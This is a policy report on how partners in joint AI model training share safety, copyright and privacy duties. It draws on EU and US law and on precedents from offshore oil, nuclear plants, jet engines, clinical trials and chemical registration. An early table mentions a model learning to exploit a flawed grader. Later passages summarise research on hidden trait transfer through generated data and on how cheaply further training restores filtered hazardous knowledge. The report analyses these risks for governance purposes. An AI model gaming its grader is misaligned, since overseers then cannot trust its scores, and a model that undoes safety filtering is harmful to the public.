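A company that only supplies data usually has no safety duties for the model its partner trains, because the EU's AI Act places those duties on the provider and the American state laws place them on whoever trains the model. Privacy law, however, can hold the supplier and the trainer jointly responsible.

### What partners contribute

The contributor generally knows where its data came from and what is wrong with it, but the partner that trains the model may see only the files.

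| Contribution | What the contributor may know | What could happen if the trainer doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed text, such as journals | Whether the licence lets a partner train on it, and how much covers dangerous biology | The trainer infringes copyright or teaches the model hazardous material |
| Records of user behaviour | What users agreed to, and whether the records contain passwords or an employer's code | The model repeats private material |
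| Expert-written tasks | Which skills the tasks teach, and any flaws in the automatic grading | The model gains a dangerous skill or learns to exploit the grader |
| Test sets | Who has copies of the questions and answers | The answers leak into training and the scores mislead |
| Another model's output | Which model wrote it, that model's faults and its terms of use | The new model picks up the faults, or the partners break the terms |

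Cursor's records of how programmers work are the best-known contribution of this kind. In the investor analysis *Why SpaceX bought Cursor*, Asplund describes developers' edits and completions as the data xAI needed to build a competitive coding model. SpaceXAI called the records anonymised, but deleting user names leaves in any passwords or customer names that someone typed into the code. Cursor was better placed than SpaceXAI to know how thorough the cleaning was.

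Another model's output can carry faults that nobody would notice by reading it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues had a model with a preference for owls generate lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists developed the same preference, although the lists never mentioned owls. The effect depended on both models starting from the same base, which is likely when partners share a checkpoint.

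### The public summary of training content

The AI Act's duty to publish a summary of the training content also applies to open-source models. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the template, which covers all stages of training and is meant to help copyright holders and others exercise their rights. The required detail depends on the source of the data.

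| Source | What the provider must publish | If a partner supplied the data |
|---|---|---|
| Text licensed from rightsholders | That licences exist, and whether they cover text, images or other material | Unclear if only the partner holds the licence |
| Scraped websites | The crawlers, the dates and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content | The same if the partner scraped for the provider, but perhaps less if it scraped for itself |
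| User data | The kinds of data and the provider's services that collected it | Probably counts as a private dataset, because this category covers only the provider's own services |
| Other private datasets | The names of the main ones if publicly known, otherwise a general description | The same |
| Synthetic data | The model that wrote it, if that model is on the market, otherwise a description | The same if the partner generated it for the provider |

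The rule on scraping may not cover millions of pages that a partner scraped for its own model before the joint project began. If the partner hands them over as a private dataset, the provider may only have to publish a general description, with no list of websites. The Commission could object that the partner was scraping on the provider's behalf, especially if the two had planned the project together.

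Partners can complete most of the summary without showing each other their data. The template does not require the exact mix of sources, and it has only three ranges for the amount of text: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. Each partner could describe its own contribution and send the description to the provider.

The list of websites is harder to compile if two partners both scraped for the provider, because the top 10% depends on the combined amounts they scraped. An outside accountant could add up the figures and give the provider only the finished list. The provider would still be responsible for the summary if a partner's figures were wrong.

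A partner's refusal to share information probably does not excuse gaps in a provider's summary of its training data. The Commission lets providers declare gaps they cannot reasonably fill, but only for models released before August 2025. Providers also have to update the summary after further training on new data, normally every six months, so they need continuing access to their partners' information.

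The summary is a poor guide to dangerous capabilities. Its section on illegal content covers material such as child sexual abuse images and terrorist content, but most virology papers are legal. A partner's collection of papers on making viruses more transmissible could therefore appear simply as scientific text. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office can request fuller technical documentation, including information about the training data. The provider would have to get that information from its partners.

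### The copyright policy

EU copyright law generally lets companies copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining, unless the rightsholder has opted out, for example through a machine-readable notice on a website. The copyright policy that the AI Act requires must include a way to identify and respect these opt-outs.

If a partner scraped the data, only that partner may know whether its crawler respected publishers' opt-outs. The provider has to describe the measures taken by third parties that supplied datasets, not just its own crawler. A publisher might also have opted out after the partner collected its pages. Training usually involves making new copies, so the partners would be wise to recheck old datasets for new opt-outs.

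### Who is responsible for personal data?

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a controller is whoever decides why and how to use personal data. Article 26 makes two companies joint controllers if they decide this together. Partners that agree to train a model on one partner's user records and choose those records together would probably qualify. A contract that calls one of them a supplier would not change that, because the test depends on what they do.

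Joint controllers must agree who will inform people about the use of their data and who will handle their requests. They must also make the essence of their agreement available to those people. Whatever the agreement says, individuals can exercise their rights against any of them. If SpaceXAI and Cursor were joint controllers and a French programmer asked SpaceXAI to erase her records, SpaceXAI could not refuse just because Cursor had collected them.

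Individuals can also claim full compensation from either controller that shares responsibility for the damage, and the company that pays can then recover the other's share. Erasure may be more difficult, because deleting a record from a dataset is fairly easy but removing its influence from a trained model is much harder, and each partner may have its own copy of the weights.

The leading case on the limits of joint control concerns Fashion ID, a German online clothing shop that put Facebook's "Like" button on its website. The button sent visitors' data to Facebook whether or not they clicked it. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in its *Judgment in Case C-40/17* (2019) that the shop could be a joint controller for collecting the data and sending it to Facebook, but not for what Facebook alone did with it afterwards. The case arose under the GDPR's predecessor, which defined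 a controller in essentially the same way.

The shop had "decisive influence" because Facebook could not have collected the data without the button, according to 5RB's *Fashion ID GmbH & Co KG v Verbraucherzentrale NRW eV*. Joint responsibility also excludes earlier steps that the parties did not decide on together, as Arthur Cox's *The Perils of Plug-ins for Website Operators* explains. If the companies rely on a legitimate interest in using the data, each needs its own, according to the law firm Wiggin.

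Suppose company A collects user records for its own product and later agrees with company B to train a joint model on them. A alone is responsible for the original collection. Both are probably responsible for the transfer and the joint training. If B then trains a separate model on the records without A's involvement, B alone is responsible for that. If A had instead sold the records and had no say in the training, the two would more likely be separate controllers, each with its own duties.

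These rules protect the people in the data. They do not apply to a dataset about dangerous viruses that contains no personal information.

### Can one partner undo another's filtering?

Developers can try to keep a model ignorant of a dangerous subject by removing text about it before training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) on language models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 550 billion tokens. They flagged documents that contained at least two listed terms associated with dangerous biology. The strictest version removed all flagged documents, about 8% of the main dataset and 9% of a smaller one used late in training.

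The filtered models scored about the same as random guessing on one set of questions about weapons-related biology, but better than chance on a multiple-choice version. Their general abilities did not noticeably suffer.

Anthropic researchers found a smaller effect when they removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*). Accuracy on harmful multiple-choice questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing.

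In both experiments, one team could filter all the data. The test in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) may resemble a partnership more closely. The researchers trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text and code, plus about 40 million tokens on each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp.

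Roland and colleagues then labelled only half of the training data, so the filter missed about half of the material on each subject. The resulting models learned roughly as much about the subjects the filter was meant to remove as an unfiltered model learns in 85% of its training. The virology that the filter missed was only about 0.1% of all the text.

An unfiltered contribution from a partner would probably work in much the same way. If lab A removes virology papers from its 10 trillion tokens but lab B supplies 20 billion tokens that include the same papers, the model learns from B's copies, and A's filter accomplishes very little.

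Small filtering mistakes also matter. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tried to keep a small model from learning Spanish when its training data mixed English and Spanish children's stories. Filtering became much less effective when even a few Spanish stories slipped through.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual medical words or word fragments from training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. But adding a few labelling errors substantially weakened the filter. Partners that label hazardous material differently could introduce such errors even if each is careful.

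All these models were far smaller than frontier models. Rathi and Radford found that filtering worked better as models grew, but they acknowledge that sufficiently capable models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that filtering misses.

A partner can also restore the missing knowledge by training the model further. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn patterns in protein sequences. The largest model, with 3 billion parameters, became worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. Further training on the removed proteins restored its performance for less than $80 of computing time. A partner may already have suitable data, which an outsider would first have to find.

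Filtering also does not stop a model from using information that someone gives it later. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could answer questions about dangerous biology when the prompt included a passage with the answer. A partner that connected the finished model to its own library of virology papers could restore much of what the filter had removed.

The best protection seems to be one filter that covers all partners' data, including the data for post-training. O'Brien and colleagues' filter used less than 1% of the compute needed for training, so compute should not be the main obstacle. A drug company might object, though, because the filter could remove the papers that made its contribution useful.

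Roland and colleagues offer a possible compromise. They trained a separate module for each sensitive subject and could switch it off afterwards. With half the labels missing, their models learned the unwanted subjects as well as they would have from 60% of normal training, compared with 85% for filtering. Partners could release a model without the virology module and keep the full version for trusted researchers. The method has not been tested on models above 5 billion parameters or with the post-training that commercial models receive.

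### Do safety frameworks cover a data supplier?

None of the framework clauses compared earlier mentions a company that supplies only data, though Anthropic's promise to assess the risks of its "actions" could cover supplying data.

Chen and colleagues link their filtering work to Anthropic's commitment to limit the harmful information its models spread. That commitment does not clearly cover data Anthropic might give to another company. A lab could exclude a virology dataset from its own training, give it to a partner and still keep a promise that covers only its own models.

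Similarly, Nvidia listed "data collaboration with Thinking Machines Lab" among the expected contributions to its coalition, but did not say what the data would be or who would check it for hazards.

### Training without handing over the data

In federated training, each partner keeps its data and trains a copy of the same model. It sends the changed weights to a coordinator, which averages them and sends the result back for another round. Partners with more data usually count for more in the average. If partner A trained on 3 million documents and partner B on 1 million, A's weights would count for three-quarters of the average and B's for one-quarter.

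The changes to the weights can reveal something about the data, so partners may hide the changes too. In secure aggregation, A could add a secret random number to each of its changes and B could subtract the same number from its corresponding change. The coordinator would see two meaningless figures, but the random numbers would cancel out when it added them.

Keeping each partner's data private protects trade secrets but weakens safety review. A reviewer can test the combined model but cannot search the data for dangerous biology, check it for leaked test answers, or confirm that each partner used the agreed filter. With secure aggregation, the reviewer also cannot tell whose data raised the model's score on a virology test.

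AI labs that keep their data separate may still be jointly responsible for it under the GDPR. The Court of Justice of the European Union has held that a company can be a joint controller without having access to the personal data.

Confidential computing could give a reviewer more assurance. The partners would load encrypted data onto protected hardware, which would run the agreed filter and then train the model. The hardware can produce a signed record of the software it ran, so the reviewer could confirm, without reading the data, that the filter ran. The record would not show whether the filter missed anything.

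Partners could also train separate modules on their own computers and then combine them, as the Allen Institute for AI did with its FlexOlmo model in 2025. A reviewer could test the model with and without each module to see which partner's contribution added a dangerous ability. If one did, the partners could leave that module out of the release, though anyone who already had a copy could put it back.

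## How do jointly owned oil wells, reactors and aircraft engines assign safety duties?

European privacy law can hold AI partners jointly responsible for personal data, but no similar rule clearly makes them jointly responsible for a model's safety. Oil companies, electricity suppliers and engine makers have worked under joint safety rules for decades. They usually put one company in charge of the shared equipment, and regulators decide which safety duties the other owners keep.

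### Offshore oil and the designated operator

A deepwater well can cost more than $100 million and find nothing, so oil companies often share the expense. Their contract, the joint operating agreement, names one of them as operator. The operator plans the well, hires the rig and directs the work. The other owners, called non-operators, pay their share of the costs and receive the same share of any oil. They can usually see the well's data, approve large expenses and opt out of some new work, but they cannot give orders on the rig. The operator normally has to compensate them for its mistakes only if it was grossly negligent or committed wilful misconduct.

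Companies that lease the seabed in US federal waters must tell the regulator who their operator is, but they keep their own duties. Under 30 CFR 250.146, reproduced in FindLaw's *Who is responsible for fulfilling leasehold obligations*, the leaseholder, the operator and whoever does the work are "jointly and severally responsible" for complying with the safety regulations. If the operator fails to meet an obligation, the regulator can require any or all of the leaseholders to meet it. A company with a 10% share could therefore have to do all the work of making an abandoned well safe, not just a tenth of it.

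### Who paid for Deepwater Horizon?

BP owned 65% of the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and Anadarko owned 25%, according to Insurance Journal's *BP, Andarko Must Face Fines for Gulf Oil Spill* (2014). MOEX, a company in the Japanese Mitsui group, held the other 10%. BP operated the well and had hired the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig from Transocean.

On 20 April 2010 the cement sealing the well failed. The blowout preventer, a device meant to close the well in an emergency, failed too. The explosion and fire killed eleven people, and oil flowed into the sea for nearly three months.

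Anadarko and MOEX approved BP's spending on the well and could follow drilling data from the rig online, but the operating agreement left the drilling decisions to BP. Anadarko later accused BP of missing critical warning signs, and at first refused to pay its share of the bills because it thought BP had probably been grossly negligent. In 2011 the trial judge, Carl Barbier, dismissed negligence claims against Anadarko and MOEX. He held that being able to see the data did not oblige them to step in.

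The Clean Water Act, however, penalises the owner of any facility that discharges oil. Anadarko argued on appeal that the oil had reached the sea through Transocean's broken pipe, so the discharge came from the rig, not the well. Anadarko and BP also blamed Transocean for the faulty blowout preventer. A Fifth Circuit panel rejected both arguments. Benavides (2014) wrote in *In re: Deepwater Horizon* that a facility discharges oil at the point where "controlled confinement is lost", which in this case was the well. Owners owe the penalty "irrespective of knowledge, intent, or fault". The panel kept to this view when the companies asked it to reconsider.

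Fault does affect the size of the penalty. Benavides cited a 1975 case in which a court held General Motors liable but fined it only $1, because nobody had shown it was at fault. In 2015 Barbier fined Anadarko $159.5 million, or $50 for each of the 3.19 million barrels spilled. The maximum for an owner that was not grossly negligent was $1,100 a barrel, or about $3.5 billion.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *One Step Closer... Fifth Circuit Affirms BP Loss on CWA Liability* (2014) describes MOEX as a passive investor that quickly settled its penalty for about $80 million. MOEX actually agreed to pay $70 million in penalties and spend $20 million on environmental projects.

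| Company | Role | Clean Water Act penalty | Other large payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| BP | Operator, 65% owner | $5.5 billion | About $65 billion in total costs by its own 2018 estimate, including the penalty |
| Anadarko | Non-operator, 25% owner | $159.5 million | $4 billion to BP, to settle BP's claims for its share of the costs |
| MOEX | Non-operator, 10% owner | $70 million | $1.07 billion to BP for the same reason, and $20 million for environmental projects |
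| Transocean | Owner of the rig | $1 billion | $400 million in criminal penalties |

Anadarko's penalty was about 3% of BP's, but it would have been about 38% if penalties had been proportional to ownership. The smaller penalty seems fair because Anadarko did not run the well, but it also rewarded the company for not getting involved. Sending engineers to question BP's cement job might have prevented the disaster, but it might also have given the government evidence that Anadarko shared the blame.

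Still, the $4 billion payment shows that passive ownership was expensive. Companies that expect to pay for an operator's mistakes have good reason to choose the operator carefully, even if they have less reason to supervise it afterwards.

### Vogtle's owners and operator

The Vogtle nuclear plant in Georgia separates ownership from operation more strictly. *Report on Status of Decommissioning Funding* (Coleman, 2025) lists four owners: Georgia Power (45.7%), Oglethorpe Power (30%), the Municipal Electric Authority of Georgia, or MEAG (22.7%), and the city of Dalton (1.6%). Southern Nuclear, which owns no share, operates the plant. Southern Nuclear and Georgia Power both belong to Southern Company, so the smaller owners may reasonably wonder whose interests the operator would put first in a dispute.

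The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s 2012 *Combined License, Vogtle Electric Generating Plant Unit 3* lists all the owners. It allows Southern Nuclear to build and operate the reactor, and allows the owners "to possess but not operate" it. The licence therefore makes clear that Southern Nuclear has to run the tests and report violations.

The licence also divides the start-up into stages. Before Southern Nuclear could load fuel, it had to complete a set of tests, and the NRC had to find that the reactor met the licence's acceptance criteria. After more tests, Southern Nuclear could run the reactor at up to 5% of full power. It then had to test the reactor again, compare the results with the designers' predicted range, and notify the NRC before raising the power further. It had to report any violation of these limits within 24 hours. The NRC made its finding in August 2022, in *Finding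 That the Acceptance Criteria in the Combined License Are Met* (2022), about ten years after it issued the licence, and building the reactor took most of that time.

The NRC must consent in writing before anyone transfers control of a reactor license. By contrast, no AI regulator had to consider how SpaceX's purchase of Cursor would affect the safety of their joint model.

### When a co-owner may owe more than its share

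After a reactor closes, its owners must pay for decommissioning, which means dismantling the plant and cleaning up the radioactive material. Each Vogtle owner saves for this in its own trust fund. The NRC's minimum estimates for the third reactor total about $551 million across the four owners, including $252 million for Georgia Power and $9 million for Dalton.

The NRC regards every co-owner of a reactor as a licensee that must comply with the licence. It normally lets co-owners divide the costs by ownership share. Under its *Final Policy Statement on the Restructuring and Economic Deregulation* (1997), however, it may consider making the other owners pay more than their shares if one defaults and public safety is at risk. This applies only in "highly unusual situations" and only to owners with more than a trivial stake.

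If Oglethorpe could not pay its $165 million, the NRC would first expect the bankruptcy courts, the financial markets and the authorities that set electricity prices to deal with the shortfall. If they all failed, it could ask Georgia Power and MEAG for the money. It would probably not ask Dalton, although it has never set an ownership percentage below which an owner is exempt.

Small owners disliked this uncertainty. *Response to Request for Reconsideration or Delay of Implementation* (Callan, 1997) reports that eight municipal and cooperative electricity systems asked the NRC to reconsider. In 1999 six utilities petitioned for a rule that would limit each owner's liability to its contractual share and require the NRC to turn to the operator first. They argued that open-ended liability would make it harder to raise money.

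The NRC denied the petition in 2000. Its *Denial of Petition for Rulemaking* pointed out that an operator may own none of the plant, so seeking money from the operator first might yield none. The NRC also wanted to remain free to act in an emergency. A co-owner that had to pay extra could still sue the defaulting owner under their contract. The NRC added that if the owners ran out of money to operate a reactor safely, it would normally order them to shut it down. The extra liability would therefore matter mostly for decommissioning, because shutting down a reactor does not remove the radioactive material.

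The Code of Federal Regulations' *Who must meet the decommissioning obligations in this subpart* makes the owners of an offshore lease jointly and severally liable for decommissioning from the start. Previous owners share that liability for obligations that arose before they left, so an oil company cannot escape the cost of plugging an old well by selling its share to a company with no money.

### One engine design, two manufacturers

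GE and France's Safran each own half of CFM International, which sells engines for many Airbus and Boeing airliners. An engine design needs a type certificate, a regulator's confirmation that it meets safety standards. CFM's French company, CFM SA, holds these certificates from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA).

CFM relies on the staff and factories of its owners, GE and Safran. Under FAA and EASA's *Working Arrangement for CFM International SA* (2015), each company designs, makes and supports its own parts of the engine. Each also assembles complete engines under licence from CFM and needs a separate approval for its factories. EASA (2024) notes that the CFM engines from the US and France are identical and interchangeable.

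CFM, GE and Safran all report failures and defects to the regulators. A regulator that wants to investigate asks CFM first, because CFM holds the certificate. This still seems to be how it works in practice. After a bird strike led to smoke in the cockpit of a Southwest Airlines Boeing 737, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published *Mitigations Concerning Load Reduction Device Activation in CFM International LEAP-1B Engines*. It addressed its recommendations to CFM, Boeing and three regulators, and made none to GE or Safran separately.

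Similarly, the FAA and EASA normally give each task to one agency, and the other accepts the result without rechecking it. They must quickly share reports of problems, and each tells the other before revoking a certificate. But each remains fully responsible for the certificates it issues and can't excuse a mistake by blaming the other.

This saves work but does not always produce the same rules. Both regulators issue airworthiness directives, which order airlines to inspect or repair their engines. EASA acknowledged in *What are the applicable ‘State of Design’ ADs for CFM International* that the two versions sometimes differ, so an airline that complies with one may not comply with the other. Some airlines must satisfy both because their insurer or aircraft leasing company requires it.

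A certificate's reliability also depends on how well the tests predict real failures. In 2018 a fan blade on a CFM engine broke during another Southwest flight, and debris knocked out a window and killed a passenger. Robert Sumwalt, then chairman of the NTSB, said the blade had failed differently from those in the certification tests. According to the NTSB's *Left Engine Failure and Subsequent Depressurization* (2019), inspections of other engines found 15 more cracked blades, bringing the total for that engine model to 23, and the FAA and EASA issued ten directives between them.

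### What the three industries have in common

In each industry, the regulator can hold one named company to account. The other owners keep some responsibility, and the equipment needs official approval before use.

| Shared equipment | Company in charge | What the other owners still owe | Approval needed first | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macondo well | BP | All the leaseholders' safety duties, jointly and severally | Permit to drill | Owners who could see the data had no duty to act on it |
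| Vogtle's third reactor | Southern Nuclear | Compliance with the licence, and normally their share of the costs | Licence, then a finding before loading fuel | The operator belongs to the largest owner's group and owns none of the plant |
| CFM engines | CFM, as certificate holder | Defect reports and approved factories | Type certificate | Two regulators can issue different orders, and tests can miss a type of failure |

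The other owners' duties are weakest before an accident, when supervision would help most. The offshore rule lets the regulator demand action from a non-operator, but until it does, the non-operator can leave everything to the operator. Vogtle's owners cannot run the reactor themselves, although they could refuse to pay for something they considered unsafe. GE and Safran are much less passive because each makes half of the engine and would have to fix its own parts.

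Most AI partnerships are probably closer to CFM in this respect. Cursor and Mistral contribute technical work and could recognise a problem that a financial investor would miss. A company that supplies only money or old data would be more like MOEX.

### When every partner can have a copy

A well or a reactor stays in one place, so its operator controls the source of the danger. A partner that holds the only copy of a joint model's weights has the same control. It can run the tests, guard the files and stop the training, which makes it a sensible choice for operator.

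The comparison gets much weaker once each partner has a copy. Suppose SpaceXAI were the named operator of a joint model and Cursor trained its own copy to find software flaws. SpaceXAI would be responsible for a system it couldn't inspect or switch off. It would make more sense to treat each company as the operator of its own copy, with a duty to warn the other about dangers both copies might share.

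CFM is a more useful comparison than the well or the reactor because its two parent companies, GE and Safran, build the same design in different places. CFM keeps one list of the parts in each engine model. Both companies' regulators have to approve any major change that could affect the engine's certified limits. GE or Safran can usually get a smaller change approved by its local regulator, and the other regulator accepts the decision. AI partners could keep a similar list of model versions and require a joint review of any further training that might push a copy over a capability threshold.

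It would be difficult to check that they followed such a rule. A company with model weights can make large changes in private, unlike an engine maker, which cannot quickly redesign an engine in secret and put it on an airliner. These changes are sometimes very cheap, as when Maiwald and colleagues restored the filtered knowledge to their protein model.

Shutting down the project does not remove the copies either, so a joint model is somewhat like a closed reactor, whose owners still have radioactive material to deal with. The offshore rule for previous owners suggests that a partner should keep some responsibility after it leaves. For AI, it would be sensible to end that responsibility only when the partner has deleted its copy and can prove it, although proving deletion is harder than proving that a well has been plugged.

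### Training without a licence

Developers in the EU and the United States do not need a regulator's approval for a training run. EU providers have to notify the Commission of some models, the US state laws let large developers write their own rules, and US federal testing is voluntary. If a joint model had a named operator, the public would know whom to ask about it, but no one would gain the power to block a training run as the NRC can block the fuelling of a reactor.

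Lawmakers could copy the staged start-up of the Vogtle nuclear plant. A developer might train a model with 10²⁵ operations, test it and report the results before using more compute. This would catch some dangerous abilities early and suit a joint project, because the partners would know when they had to agree.

However, Southern Nuclear could compare its test results with values engineers had calculated from the design. AI developers can predict a model's average performance fairly well, but they cannot reliably predict which dangerous abilities it will have at a given amount of compute. A regulator would therefore have to rely much more on the tests themselves, and a weak test can miss an ability. The broken fan blade shows that tests can miss problems even in an industry that has certified engines for decades.

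Developers would also object to the delay. Vogtle's ten years are a poor guide to how long an AI licence would take, since there is no reactor to build, but even a three-month review would disrupt the plans of AI companies, which now release new models every few months. In the meantime, partners can set up their own stages by contract, though no regulator would step in if they agreed to skip one.

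### Harm from users far away

The courts could trace the Macondo oil to one well and count the barrels. With an AI model, a user in another country may cause harm by combining the model's advice with information from elsewhere. Investigators might never learn which model the user consulted or, if the partners each released a version, whose version it was.

Stolen weights are an easier case. A checkpoint that leaves the partners' computers without permission has escaped from "controlled confinement" much as the oil did. A law could fine every partner that owned the model, regardless of which one was careless, and consider fault when setting the amount. That would give each partner a reason to check the others' security. The EU's AI Act is milder. It lets the Commission fine a provider only for an intentional or negligent breach, and it does not automatically extend the fine to the provider's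 partners.

Engines also cause harm far from the factory, and aviation deals with this fairly well. Regulators know where the engines are, airlines report faults, and an airworthiness directive can ground an aircraft until someone has inspected it. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can respond similarly, and often faster, by changing the filters or withdrawing the model. But if the partners have published the weights, they have no list of users and no way to order a repair. Unlike an airline, which wants safe engines, someone planning an attack wants the model to keep its dangerous ability.

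### Should passive AI partners be liable?

Joint and several responsibility would let the Commission hold any partner responsible, as the offshore regulator can. Large partners would then have less reason to make a small company the provider in order to keep EU fines low.

Small contributors, such as a university that supplied a dataset, might refuse to take part if they could become responsible for the whole model. An exemption for owners with trivial shares, like the NRC's, could address this, but the size of a partner's share is a poor guide to danger in AI. A partner with 2% of a joint company and a full copy of the weights can do more harm than a partner with 40% and no copy. It seems better to assign the heaviest duties to the partners who hold the weights and those who can change or release the model.

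Partners that share liability also need the right to inspect the work and a duty to respond to what they find. Anadarko could watch data from the Macondo well during drilling, but the operating agreement gave it no role in deciding how to respond. An AI partner that receives every test result but cannot delay a release would be in much the same position.

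## How do clinical trials and chemical registration divide duties between partners?

Oil, nuclear and aviation regulators usually want one named company in charge of shared equipment. Drug and chemical regulators let partners divide more of their duties by contract, and the law assigns any duty the contract leaves out. A similar rule could help AI partners, because their contracts will probably leave out some duties, such as retesting the model after one partner trains it further.

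### Co-sponsors of European drug trials

Every drug trial in the EU has a sponsor, which is responsible for starting and managing it. According to EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2012)369* (2012), the European Commission thought a single sponsor per trial was clearly preferable, because the authorities could then get all the information and action they needed from one body. But loose networks of researchers were starting more and more trials, and some struggled to choose one sponsor or set up a joint organisation.

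Participants in a 2009 workshop generally arrived believing that the earlier law ruled out shared sponsorship, according to European LeukemiaNet's *Final Report Co-Sponsorship Workshop* (2009). They learned that the UK expressly allowed it and that the French regulator had approved at least one trial with two sponsors.

Under Article 72 of the EU's clinical trials regulation (536/2014), each co-sponsor has all of a sponsor's responsibilities unless the co-sponsors divide them in a written contract. If the contract doesn't assign a responsibility, all the co-sponsors have it. Suppose a hospital and a university sponsor a trial together, and their contract assigns safety reports to the hospital and the monitoring of trial sites to the university. If the contract doesn't say who keeps the trial records, both must keep them for at least 25 years.

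Co-sponsors of a clinical trial can divide almost all their duties, but they must name a sponsor for each of three jobs: handling the application for approval, answering questions from participants, doctors and authorities, and carrying out corrective measures if a country suspends the trial, revokes its approval or orders a change. One sponsor can do all three.

A sponsor can hire another organisation to do any of its tasks but remains responsible for them. National law separately governs liability for injuries to patients.

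The Commission proposed changes to the trial rules in December 2025, and health ministers first debated them in June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*. A Council of the EU working document shows no change to Article 72.

### Written transfers in American drug trials

In the United States, a clinical trial sponsor can transfer some or all of its duties to a contract research organisation, a company that runs trials for others (21 CFR 312.52). The sponsor must describe the transfer in writing and, unless it is transferring all its duties, list each one it transfers. Any duty missing from the list stays with the sponsor.

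The sponsor also has to send the list to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), according to FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations Part 4*. The regulator therefore knows which company to ask about each duty. A contractor that fails to perform a duty it has taken on faces the same regulatory action as a sponsor would, but in Europe the sponsor remains responsible for work it has delegated.

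AI partners would find some of these duties hard to copy. If a doctor running part of a trial breaks the rules, the sponsor must promptly either correct the problem or stop sending the drug, end the doctor's participation and have any remaining supplies returned or disposed of. If the sponsor decides that the drug poses an unreasonable and significant risk, it must stop the affected trials within five working days. A lead AI developer could easily stop sending checkpoints to a careless partner, but it would have trouble proving that the partner had deleted those it already had.

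### One ethics board for many hospitals

In the United States, an institutional review board (IRB) has to approve the ethics and safety of most studies on people before they start. Hospitals in the same study used to hold separate reviews. Since January 2018, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) has required most of the multi-site studies it funds to use a single board. A similar rule for other federally funded research followed in January 2020, according to NIH's *Single IRB for Multi-Site or Cooperative Research*. The FDA proposed its own version in 2022.

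Each hospital still has to protect its own study participants. According to draft guidance from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the 2020 rule can apply even if the institutions do quite different work, such as one recruiting patients and another analysing samples. AI partners often divide their work similarly.

A single review board can approve hospitals quickly once it has the paperwork. In *The IRB Reliance Exchange (IREx)*, Serdoz, Edwards and colleagues (2022) used records from an online platform for these reviews. Boards took a median of 33 days to approve the first hospital in a study and 12 days to approve each later one after receiving its application. But in 2020 a median of 108 days passed between the first hospital's approval and a later hospital's application. Serdoz and colleagues suspect that local research teams spent much of that time preparing paperwork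 and working out their own hospital's procedures.

The time savings seem to come mostly from the later hospitals. *Navigating the challenges of initiating pediatric device trials* describes a case in which the first approval took 11 months, but later hospitals needed only about one month each.

A European study of brain injuries suggests that combining central and local review is slow. Central review took a median of 138 days and local review 50, according to *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol*, but the central figure combines several systems. Approval took 98 days where one central decision covered the whole country, and 189 days where other hospitals had to add an extensive local review. The 50-day figure comes from only ten centres, so it is a weak basis for preferring local review.

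*Implementation of single IRB review for multisite human subjects research* (Green, Goodman and colleagues, 2023) reports on a workshop where participants complained that some American hospitals practically repeated the full ethics review that a single board was supposed to do for all sites. This is understandable, since hospitals remain responsible for the research on their premises. AI partners may face the same problem. If each is responsible for a joint model, each will want to test it, even if they have agreed to rely on one evaluator.

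Management also affects start-up time. *Accelerating start-up cycles in investigator-initiated multicenter clinical trials* (Hillery, Majkowski and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 trials that used single review boards. Hospitals took a median of 133 days to get ready when they had a standard schedule, a dedicated guide and a tracking system, and 277 days in trials without the standard schedule, where leaders let them work at their own pace. The researchers did not assign these methods at random, and two of the faster trials were urgent COVID-19 studies, so better management may explain only part of the difference.

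Nobody seems to know whether single review has made research less safe. *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by the US government's audit office (GAO), found that regulators had not assessed how well review boards protect people, partly because they lacked validated measures. Regulators have since consulted experts on possible measures but had not introduced any by GAO's latest update.

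Morain, Bollinger and colleagues (2024) report in *Local context review by single institutional review boards* that the most common worry about a single review board is that it will be too distant to notice something local. Green and colleagues warn that it could approve research that breaks a state's law, or fail to notice that a "standard" treatment is not standard at one of the hospitals. Serdoz and colleagues heard of researchers who started work after their own hospital's sign-off, unaware that they also needed the single board's approval. But separate reviews often contradicted one another, and there is some evidence that they protected people less well.

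An outside evaluator of a joint AI model would also need information from each partner. Otherwise, the evaluator might test the shared weights thoroughly without knowing that one partner planned to connect the model to laboratory equipment.

### Registering chemicals together

Companies that make or import at least a tonne of a chemical a year in the EU generally have to register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) under the REACH regulation. *Manufacturers and Importers*, from the Irish regulator HSA, explains that companies with the same chemical have to register it jointly, which reduces animal testing and costs.

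With the other companies' agreement, one company, the lead registrant, files the shared information on the chemical's hazards and classification. Under *Joint submission of data by multiple registrants* (2020), the text of REACH's Article 11, the others then separately file information such as their company details and production volumes. They can choose whether to file a joint chemical safety report.

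The companies also share the cost of the tests. Since 2016, their agreements have had to list and justify each cost and adjust everyone's share when another company joins, according to Citeline's *EC Adopts Reg Clarifying REACH Joint Submission, Data-Sharing Duties*. If three companies split a €300,000 bill equally and a fourth joins on the same terms, the fourth pays €75,000 and each of the first three gets €25,000 back.

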